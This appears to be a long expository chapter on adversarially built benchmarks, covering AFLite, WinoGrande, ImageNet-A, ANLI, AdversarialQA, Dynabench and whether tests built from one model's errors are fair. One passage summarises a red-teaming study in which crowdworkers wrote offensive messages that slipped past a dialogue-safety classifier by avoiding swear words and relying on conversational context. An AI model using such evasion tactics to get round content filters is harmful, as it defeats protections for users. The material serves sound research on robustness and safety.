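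Recent audits raise doubts about what any of these scores measure. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's.

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending that is utterly implausible | 85.1% |
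| Bad grammar or typing errors in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Bad grammar or typing errors in the right ending | 24.1% |
| More than one right ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the recorded one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The makers wanted endings that people would find absurd, so the first row partly reflects their success. But models that write much better than GPT did in 2018 can now reject an ending without reading the context if it would be absurd in any context.

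Chizhov and colleagues repeated the test that had exposed SWAG's weakness. When they removed the context, ten models gave the same answer as before about 68 percent of the time on average. They go a little too far in concluding that the context plays no decisive role in most questions, because the context and the endings can each be enough to produce the same answer. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Their figures imply that when Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, could compare all four endings, it scored about 92 percent with the context and 70 percent without it. The context raised its score more than it had raised BERT's on SWAG, but the model achieved most of its score without it.

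The faults also make the highest scores look suspicious. If 8 percent of questions have two equally good endings, a model that chose endings only by how much sense they made would lose about 4 points by guessing on those questions. It would lose another point on questions where the recorded answer is worse than an alternative, for a score of about 95 percent, close to the human figure. A score of 99 percent suggests that a model uses some other cue to identify the ending a person wrote, or that the answers were in its training data. Gemini's counts are too uncertain to confirm this.

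In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 datasets against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exam questions. Every HellaSwag question in their sample broke at least two rules. That result sounds worse than it is, because some of the rules require a clear, direct question, which a sentence-completion test doesn't contain. Their judges also found more than one right answer in 18 percent of questions, over twice the share that Gemini found.

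Repairs have only partly worked. According to Balepur and colleagues, GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, reduced the share of questions with several right answers from 18 to 4 percent, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68 to 79 percent. Automatically rewritten questions still need human checking. For *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a language model turned 1,600 questions into 24,260 variants, and the researchers kept fewer than half after finding that some had several right answers and others had wrong answers that were too simple.

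### AFLite: removing items instead of replacing answers

SWAG's method has two practical drawbacks. It needs a generator that can produce many wrong answers, and it trains a new model in every round, which takes a lot of computation with a model the size of BERT. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a method that requires less computation and deletes predictable items from an existing dataset. A large network converts each item into a list of numbers once, and AFLite then trains only simple linear classifiers on those numbers.

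AFLite gives every item a predictability score. It splits the data at random many times, trains a classifier on one part each time and records its predictions for the other part. The score of item $i$ is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{right predictions for } i \text{ when held out}}{\text{all predictions for } i \text{ when held out}} .$$

Suppose a dataset has five items, and each classifier trains on two and predicts the other three. There are ten ways to choose the two, so each item is held out six times. Let the removal threshold be 0.75, and let the method remove at most two items per round.

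| Invented item | Right predictions out of 6 | Score | After the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.00 | removed |
| B | 6 | 1.00 | removed |
| C | 5 | 0.83 | kept for now |
| D | 3 | 0.50 | kept |
| E | 1 | 0.17 | kept |

C is above the threshold but stays because the method has already removed two items, A and B. It then trains new classifiers on C, D and E. If C was predictable only because A and B contained the same clue, the new classifiers may get it wrong, which would lower its score to 0. If they also get D and E wrong, no score reaches 0.75 and the filtering stops with three items left. Filtering in rounds keeps items like C, whose clue stops being useful once the others are removed.

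E's score is low because the classifiers almost never predict its recorded answer. The item may be difficult, or it may be mislabelled, as some items in Gururangan and colleagues' hard set probably were.

Le Bras and colleagues later supplied a theory for AFLite. Ideally, one would search all subsets with at least $n$ items for the one on which classifiers of a given type have the lowest expected accuracy on held-out items. This is infeasible for a real dataset because the number of subsets is exponential. AFLite approximates the search by repeatedly removing the items that contribute most to that accuracy. They tested it on artificial data with false clues planted in 75 percent of the items, and it removed most of those items.

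### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues used AFLite to make a much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. They proceeded as follows:

1. Online workers wrote pairs of almost identical sentences with different answers. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, which made the topics more varied. This produced 77,000 questions.
2. Three other workers checked each question. It passed if most of them answered correctly, agreed that one option was clearly better and could not find the answer from the words next to the pronoun. About 53,000 passed.
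3. The researchers trained RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of these and discarded them. They used this RoBERTa to convert the other 47,000 into lists of numbers.
4. In each round, they trained 64 linear classifiers on 10,000 random questions apiece and calculated the predictability scores.
5. They removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions with a score of at least 0.75, and repeated this until fewer than 500 qualified.

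The filter left 12,282 questions. The best model scored 79.1 percent on the test questions, compared with 94.0 percent for people. To reach that score, it trained on the roughly 31,000 removed questions as well as questions the filter kept.

AFLite found patterns that counting words would miss. In one pair it removed, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The positive word, "exciting", refers to the balls he loves, and the negative word, "dull", refers to the blocks he ignores. Sakaguchi and colleagues call this a bias because a model could match positive with positive and ignore the rest. But people love exciting things, and a person would probably reason the same way. Some of what AFLite removes may be knowledge that the test was supposed to measure.

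Filtering also broke up some of the sentence pairs that Levesque and colleagues had relied on, because AFLite can remove one sentence of a pair and keep the other. About a third of the remaining questions have no partner, and a program with a fixed preference for one option no longer gets exactly half of these right.

WinoGrande has lasted somewhat better than HellaSwag. Jev scores 91.4 percent on it, still below the human figure. Chizhov and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 58.9 percent when given whole questions and 49.8 percent, no better than guessing, when given only the options. The options are single words such as "trophy" and "suitcase", so they contain few stylistic clues.

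### Filtering an existing benchmark

Le Bras and colleagues then applied AFLite to SNLI. They made a strict version as a harder test, using three models to represent the items.

| Model used in filtering | Training items left | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SNLI) | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| An older network | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
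| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The method is most often associated with the fall from 92.6 to 62.6 percent. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent after training on 92,000 random items. The repeated rounds mattered more, since RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent when the researchers removed the same number of items in one pass with one model.

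However, human accuracy also fell, by 10.3 points. Le Bras and colleagues calculated it from the labels that five people had given each item when SNLI was made, so the fall means that people disagreed more often on the items that survived. They accept that AFLite may have removed some items just because they were easy. RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above the human figure to 15.2 below it, and no one knows how much of that change comes from removing shortcuts and how much from disputed labels. RoBERTa lost only 21 points when the filtering used BERT, so part of its 30-point loss comes from being tested on items that were filtered using RoBERTa itself. Even in the strictest version, a model given only the hypothesis scores 48.5 percent, compared with about a third for guessing, so some clues remain.

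A better test of the method is whether it produces better training data. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 of the 550,000 training items. They trained RoBERTa on the filtered items, on 182,000 random items or on all 550,000, and tested each version on other inference datasets. The HANS results cover only the items on which McCoy and colleagues' shortcut rules fail.

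| Test | All 550,000 items | 182,000 random items | 182,000 filtered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

RoBERTa scored higher on HANS when trained on the filtered third of the data than when trained on all of it, and far higher than when trained on a random third. This is good evidence that RoBERTa had been learning shortcuts from the removed items. However, the correct answer to every HANS item used here is "not entailed", so a model that had only become less likely to answer "entailed" would also improve.

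Results on the other tests were mixed. Adversarial NLI is an inference dataset that people wrote in three rounds to fool current models. After further training on each round's examples, RoBERTa trained first on filtered SNLI data beat RoBERTa trained first on all of SNLI by 6.6 points in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 2.7 in the third. But on questions that need world knowledge, RoBERTa did best when trained on the random items, and on the noise tests it performed almost equally well with all three training sets. The full dataset led to higher scores than the filtered one on questions about who did what to whom (72.6 against 69.9 percent) and on tests with distracting additions (73.5 against 72.0 percent). Filtering seems to have made RoBERTa rely less on the shortcuts that HANS targets and helped it on Adversarial NLI, but it did not make the model more robust on every kind of test.

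### Photographs that fool a classifier

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to image recognition by collecting unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. The paper cites HellaSwag and WinoGrande but describes such work as concurrent, and it credits the technique to a 1995 work on selecting examples for object detection, so the idea may not have come from language datasets. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the group, also calls the photographs "hard-negative examples", which recalls the practice that Szegedy and colleagues had compared to their own training method.

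Their main dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. The researchers chose classes that are hard to confuse, so that mistaking one for another would be a serious error. For dragonflies, the selection went like this:

| Stage | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations | 81,413 |
| Misclassified by two versions of the ResNet-50 network, with low confidence in the right label | 8,925 |
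| After limiting how often any one confusion could appear | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand as clear and correctly labelled | 80 |

SWAG's filter and AFLite remove the easiest material, while this procedure keeps only some of the hardest. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2 percent on the finished dataset, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90 percent on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90 percent, based on the graduate students who built the dataset. The 2 percent score is a poor guide to how often a classifier fails in use, because so few photographs were kept. Of the dragonfly photographs, for example, the filter rejected 89 percent as too easy, and only about one in a thousand reached the final dataset.

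ImageNet-A also fits the definition that Zellers and colleagues gave for SWAG. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80 percent of the photographs, it still scored below 2 percent on the rest.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17 percent, and one trained to resist small pixel changes, the original kind of adversarial example, scored 1.68 percent. The difference is only about 37 photographs and comes from one network of each type, so it is safer to conclude that adversarial training did not help than that it did harm. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised the score to 11.41 percent, and the best of the newer designs reached 28.2 percent.

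AFLite gave only a small benefit on ImageNet-A. Le Bras and colleagues used it to select 40 percent of ImageNet's training images. A large network trained on these scored 10.4 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for a random 40 percent. Using the full training set helped much more, raising the score to 20.6 percent.

A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier is less confident about pictures of unfamiliar things than about ordinary pictures. Its 2,000 pictures show things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and all were selected because ResNet-50 assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. On a scale where chance is about 16.7 percent and perfect separation of the two kinds of picture is 100, ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent and the best network tested scored 24.8.

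*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) objects that ImageNet-A is hard largely because of its backgrounds. Compared with ordinary ImageNet pictures, the object is often small, the surroundings cluttered or the setting unusual, such as a stingray on a beach. The researchers tested this by adding an object detector, which first finds the regions that may contain an object. One network's accuracy rose from 7.43 to 22.31 percent, and a stronger one's rose from 38.09 to 45.74 percent. Finding the object is therefore a substantial part of the problem, but not all of it, because classifiers still did much worse than people after the researchers cropped out the backgrounds by hand.

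Their results also qualify the finding about adversarial training. A variant called AdvProp, which trains on altered images alongside the originals, brought the stronger network to 44.70 percent without a detector and 53.95 percent with one. The 53.95 percent score was the highest in 2021 for a model trained only on ImageNet, so it does not show what current models can do. Scores from models trained on billions of web images would be harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that such collections may come from the same websites as ImageNet-A.

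## People writing questions against a live model

In adversarial data collection, people write new items while a live model answers them, and researchers keep the ones that fool it. SWAG's filter and AFLite, by contrast, can only keep, remove or swap existing items. The writers have no gradient to follow, but they can see the model's answer, guess at the cause of a mistake and try again. The image experiments limited how far an altered image could differ from the original, which was meant to keep the original label correct. Written items don't have to resemble an original, so other people have to check that the recorded answers are right.

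### Breakers, quiz writers and offensive messages

The idea came into language research from computer security. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted a contest in which some teams build secure programs and others try to break them. In the adapted version, "builders" trained systems, mainly to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. "Breakers" studied the systems' answers on sample sentences, then wrote pairs, each made of a real sentence and a slightly changed copy. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!" to trap a system that treats "mad" as negative.

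These breakers still had to stay close to an original sentence, and they had no live model to test their changes on. One team borrowed its method from adversarial examples in computer vision. It scored 19.3 under the contest's formula, compared with 31.2 and 28.7 for two teams that relied on their knowledge of language. The labels were the weak point, since the breakers set them themselves. One changed sentence, about a film "just willing enough" to enjoy its own weirdness, was labelled "positive", and all six systems got it wrong. But the sentence also calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so some readers would disagree with the label. Ettinger and colleagues found several labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future.

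Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, dropped the closeness rule and had people write questions against a live model. They cite Szegedy and colleagues on the value of adversarial examples, and argue that human writers can produce more varied ones than a program can. They used Quizbowl, a competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed, they saw the model's five best guesses and the words that had influenced it most. For the neural model, the software used the gradient to choose these words, so the gradient helped the writers a little.

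In one example, a writer wants a question about Brahms and mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed the composer the pieces behind the *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model immediately answers correctly, because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the model answers Chopin. Later the work's English title also leads the model to Brahms, so the writer translates the title into German.

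In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Experienced players answered 89.7 percent of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2 percent of ordinary questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A neural model's accuracy fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent on questions written against a search-based system, but questions written against a neural network hardly affected the search-based system. The leading Quizbowl program, which had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the adversarial ones.

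In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) added retraining. They asked online workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two attempts at each point. They collected 1,000 such messages per round, retrained the classifier on them and had the workers attack the new version. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

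To fool the classifier, the workers had to find subtler insults. Swear words appeared in 18.2 percent of the offensive messages that people wrote with no model to fool, but in at most 2.6 percent of those they wrote against the classifier. Retraining improved the classifier on the subtler messages but made it worse on the original test set of Wikipedia comments, where F1 for the offensive class fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The classifier was also less secure than the workers' falling scores suggest, since their average rose again to 2.89 when they could reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message. A message can be harmless by itself but offensive in context, as when "Reading the menu doesn't count" is a reply to someone who has just said they love to read.

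*Mastering the Dungeon* (2017) is another forerunner. As Dinan and colleagues describe it, workers taught a program to follow instructions and earned a bonus for examples that produced a better model than another worker's did, rather than for fooling the model.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, cite all of these forerunners and applied the cycle to natural language inference on a much larger scale. Their dataset, usually called ANLI, took three rounds. Each went as follows:

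1. A writer receives a short passage and a label, such as "entailment", and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The target model, the one the writer is trying to fool, gives its answer, and the writer sees the probability of each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the others.
3. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it may have failed, and two other people label the pair. The pair counts as a verified error if both agree with the writer. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides.
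4. The researchers use only verified errors for the development and test sets. The training set also includes hypotheses that the model got right.
5. They train a stronger model on the old and new data and start the next round with new passages.

In one case from the first round, the passage is about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist, and mentions "his assassination". The writer needed an entailed hypothesis and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model answered "neutral". The writer explained that an assassination requires another person, and that the model probably did not recognise the phrase "laid waste". Both verifiers chose "entailment", so the pair became a verified error. The label is defensible, but people usually use "lay waste to" for places, seldom for a person. The writer fooled the model partly by using odd English that an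 ordinary user might never write.

| Round | Target model | Passages | Errors by the writer's label | Verified errors | Average tries per verified error | Average time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
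| 3, Wikipedia only | Same as in round 3 | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The models became harder to fool. Verified errors rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.6 percent, because of the new kinds of text, while the rate on Wikipedia passages kept falling. The number of tries is less reliable evidence because the limit doubled after the first round. In the second and third rounds, verifiers confirmed only about half of the errors implied by the writers' own labels.

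### Why the first target scores zero

The BERT model scored exactly zero on the first test set because the researchers built that set only from pairs it had got wrong. Its verified error rate of 18.3 percent is a much better guide to how often the writers could fool it. In the later rounds, the researchers picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so a model could be right about a pair that had fooled one of the others. These models scored about 20 percent on their own rounds, well below the 33 percent expected from guessing.

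The table shows how RoBERTa's accuracy changed as Nie and colleagues added training data. FEVER is a collection of claims to check against evidence.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% |
| Also FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% |
| Also round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Also round 2 (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% |
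| Also round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

Training on a round's data greatly improved accuracy on that round's test set but barely improved it on later ones. Part of this gap follows from the design, since each new test set consists of questions the latest target model got wrong. But the first round's training data also did not improve accuracy on the third round, which the writers wrote against a different model.

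Nie and colleagues also checked for the flaw that Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues had found in SNLI. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent on the three rounds. In the second and third rounds, giving the model the passage added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that these rounds are so hard that a leading model can do little better than guess from the hypothesis. However, those guesses were right well above the one-third of the time expected by chance, so the writers must have left some clues. A model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses did no better than chance, so most of these clues were new.

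In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert sorted all 3,200 development pairs by the reasoning they require. Numbers and dates mattered in 40.8 percent of pairs in the first round, 38.5 percent in the second and 20.3 percent in the third. Williams and colleagues had reasoned that a model trained on such pairs would improve at them, so the writers would turn to other weaknesses. But the share barely changed across the first two rounds, when all the passages came from Wikipedia, and nearly halved when the third round added other texts. The change of texts may therefore explain much of the fall.

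The expert disagreed with the recorded label in only 2 to 3 percent of pairs. But some correct labels become wrong over time. In one pair, the passage describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, both called *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The writer reasoned that this was true because the year was 2019, so the label "entailment" became wrong when that year ended.

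### Three targets of different strength

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the target model's strength. They trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and had people write questions against each model separately. The writer highlighted the right answer in the passage, and the model won if its answer had an F1 overlap of more than 40 percent with the highlighted one. The 36,000 questions that beat a model became the AdversarialQA dataset.

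| Target model | Its F1 on SQuAD | Share of writers' attempts that beat it | F1 of people on the questions | Exact answers from a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 | 11.6% |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 | 16.1% |

The questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, even after the researchers removed test questions for which none of three other people gave the writer's answer. The last column shows how much the results depend on chance. By design, each original target model got none of the questions exactly right. When the researchers retrained the same model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, the new copy got 12 to 19 percent exactly right, so some of the original errors were specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several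 target models at once, as ANLI's later rounds did.

Training on questions written against a weak model still helped a stronger model answer adversarial questions. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa had an F1 of 22.1 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Training on the same number of questions written against BiDAF raised this to 39.9, and training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised it only slightly further, to 41.0. The RoBERTa questions also reduced performance on ordinary questions more. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 82.8 after ordinary training, 80.0 after training on the BiDAF questions and 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa questions. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of training on them alone, eliminated this loss.

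The questions written against BiDAF, however, did not remain a hard test for long. After training on all the datasets together, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 74.1 on those questions, close to the human score of 78.5. It reached 52.7 on the questions written against RoBERTa itself.

### Dynabench and the benchmark that would never wear out

The ANLI paper had presented its dataset as a moving target, because people could collect another round if models solved it. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website for doing this on many tasks, starting with four. Anyone could try to fool a current model in a web browser, and other people would check the successful attempts. The site would measure progress by the validated error rate (confirmed model errors divided by attempts) instead of by a score on a fixed test.

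| Task | Validated error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues take these rates as clear proof that language processing was far from solved. The 33 percent rate for inference is puzzling because ANLI's three rounds account for 169,265 of the examples and had an overall verified error rate of 9.5 percent. The roughly 1,000 newer examples could not have raised the overall rate that far even if all of them had fooled the model, so the figure must come from some other count.

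The hate speech project offers better evidence that the method is useful. Trained analysts wrote the entries, and the researchers retrained the model after every round. The final model scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. But after the first round, the analysts also wrote a minimally changed version of about half the entries with the opposite label, much like a contrast set. Those pairs may have contributed as much to the improvement as the effort to fool the model. In the sentiment project, some workers edited a sentence from a real review while others wrote from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied.

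If the people writing questions for a changing benchmark concentrate on the newest model's weaknesses, later models could forget what earlier rounds taught, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all rounds and on good fixed test sets. They concede that nobody can account for models that do not yet exist. The method is also expensive. Writing and checking an ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI example and $0.64 for one from MultiNLI, and the price is likely to rise as models get harder to fool.

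The first extension, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), let researchers upload their models to run in the cloud, so they could be compared on speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. The second, *Dynatask* (2022), provided tools for creating new tasks. Both made testing easier, but people still had to write and check every item in a new round. The benchmark was meant to be renewed endlessly, but in its first form it had between two and four rounds per task. Researchers used ANLI's three finished rounds as a fixed test. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, scored barely above chance on them when given only a few examples to learn from. That result is too old to indicate how current models would do.

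### Does training on these items make models more robust?

People trying to fool a model may write different questions than they otherwise would, even when the model isn't fooled. To separate this effect from the effect of keeping only the questions a model gets wrong, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). All workers wrote five questions per passage, from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, for the same base pay. Those facing a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

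The researchers then made training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for example, one set contained those two, another contained two random questions from the same adversarial group, and a third contained two ordinary questions. The table shows the share of questions that RoBERTa, which was not a target in this experiment, answered exactly right after training on each set of about 11,300 questions. DROP is a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, and its makers had also used a live model to reject easy questions. BioASQ covers biomedical texts, NewsQA covers news, and TriviaQA covers trivia.

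| Training questions | *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa as target | DROP | BioASQ | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| Random, from writers trying to fool BERT | 21.3% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 24.4% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead. Random questions from the adversarial group generally made better training data than only the ones that had fooled the model. The writers had probably learned what the model was good at and avoided it, so a new model trained only on the old one's failures would get little practice at ordinary questions. Among the validation questions from the experiment with BERT, 148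 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled the model.

That experiment had a single round, whereas Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, taken from old books, and had workers write hypotheses that either followed from a passage or did not. One group of workers had no model to fool, another tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed checking. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses on the same ten passages without looking at any model's answers.

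The model trained on ordinary hypotheses was the most accurate after four rounds but had fallen behind by the twentieth. The model trained on hypotheses written against the retrained target reached 84.4 percent, with 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary ones, while people scored 93.2 percent. Adversarial hypotheses cost about twice as much each, but accuracy from training on ordinary ones had levelled off, so buying more of those would have helped little. The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied and had fewer patterns that gave away the answer. A model given only the hypotheses scored 69.7 percent on those written against the retrained target and 75.4 percent on the ordinary ones.

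The two experiments are compatible. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and ordinary data was also better in the early rounds of the longer experiment. With more rounds and repeated retraining, writers have to find new weaknesses, and together the rounds cover more of the task. The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on other datasets, whereas the 26 percent reduction applies to new hypotheses about passages the model had already trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and MultiNLI, all three performed about the same as each other and as the model they started from. So neither experiment found that adversarial data made models better at reading in general.

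Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data helped on some outside tests but not others. Accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 62 percent on a test of negation and about 85 percent on SNLI's "hard" items. The model improved most on numerical reasoning because ANLI contained many examples of it, as the question writers had often used numbers to fool the early models.

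Covering a whole task this way could be very expensive. Wallace and colleagues collected about 690 checked hypotheses per passage, and their model was still nine points short of human accuracy. Collecting as many for each of ANLI's 10,776 passages would mean about 7.4 million hypotheses, which would cost about $7.4 million at ANLI's price. Fewer might be enough if what a model learns from one passage carries over to others, but the results on HANS and MultiNLI give little reason to expect that.

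## Whether a test built on one model's errors is fair to others

When a model does badly on an adversarial dataset, people may draw any of four conclusions:

1. The items are hard for the target model.
2. The items are hard for all models.
3. The items measure the ability that the test's makers had in mind.
4. A model that fails on the items lacks robustness.

The claim about the target is true by construction, so we learn very little from it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The other three claims don't follow from the target's low score, so each needs its own evidence.

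### Two equally good models

Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 items wrong, with 10 of those items in common. A test maker keeps only the 20 items that the first model got wrong. The first model now scores 0 percent and the second 50 percent, although they did equally well on the original 100. If the test maker had used the second model's errors, the scores would be reversed.

If two models each score 80 percent on a 100-question test, and the 20 questions the first model missed become a new test, the first model scores zero on it and the second model's score depends on how many errors the two share. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about four, and the second model would score 80 percent, the same as on the full test. If they shared all 20, both would score zero. The gap between two equally able models on the new test therefore measures only how different their errors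 are.

If we add three mislabelled items to the original 100 and both models answer them correctly, the test will mark those answers wrong.

| Items kept | Number | Share mislabelled | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | 2.9% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Marked wrong for the first model | 23 | 13.0% | 0% | 43.5% |
| Marked wrong for both models | 13 | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |

Selection discards most of the good items and keeps all the bad ones. If the target makes $e$ real errors and $m$ mislabelled items count against it, the mislabelled share of the new test is

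$$\frac{m}{m+e}.$$

As models improve, real errors ($e$) become rarer, but mislabelled items ($m$) do not. If the target model made only three real errors, half of the new test would be mislabelled. Keeping only the items that both models fail treats the two equally, but it increases the share of mislabelled items.

### Are the items hard for every model?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the same filtering with 18 different target models. They used SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered these with AFLite, the method that had produced WinoGrande, but trained its simple classifiers only on the training items and then used them to remove predictable items from a separate evaluation set. They tested all 18 models on every filtered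 version.

The filtered items were harder for almost every model, and stronger targets generally produced harder sets. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest target, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent. On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the target got stronger.

The models' ranking depended on the target. With strong targets, scores on SNLI and MultiNLI spanned only about ten points, so a few items could move a model several places. On the two tests of common sense, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The best models could only fall, so their drops alone are weak evidence, but models in the middle of the ranking fell too.

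Datasets written by people showed a similar pattern. Phang and colleagues trained the models on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI and AdversarialQA. About half of the models scored no better than chance on ANLI's first round, and on the later rounds only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance. RoBERTa, the target in those later rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger targets were harder for every model. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on filtering, because only two of the tested models had been targets for these datasets.

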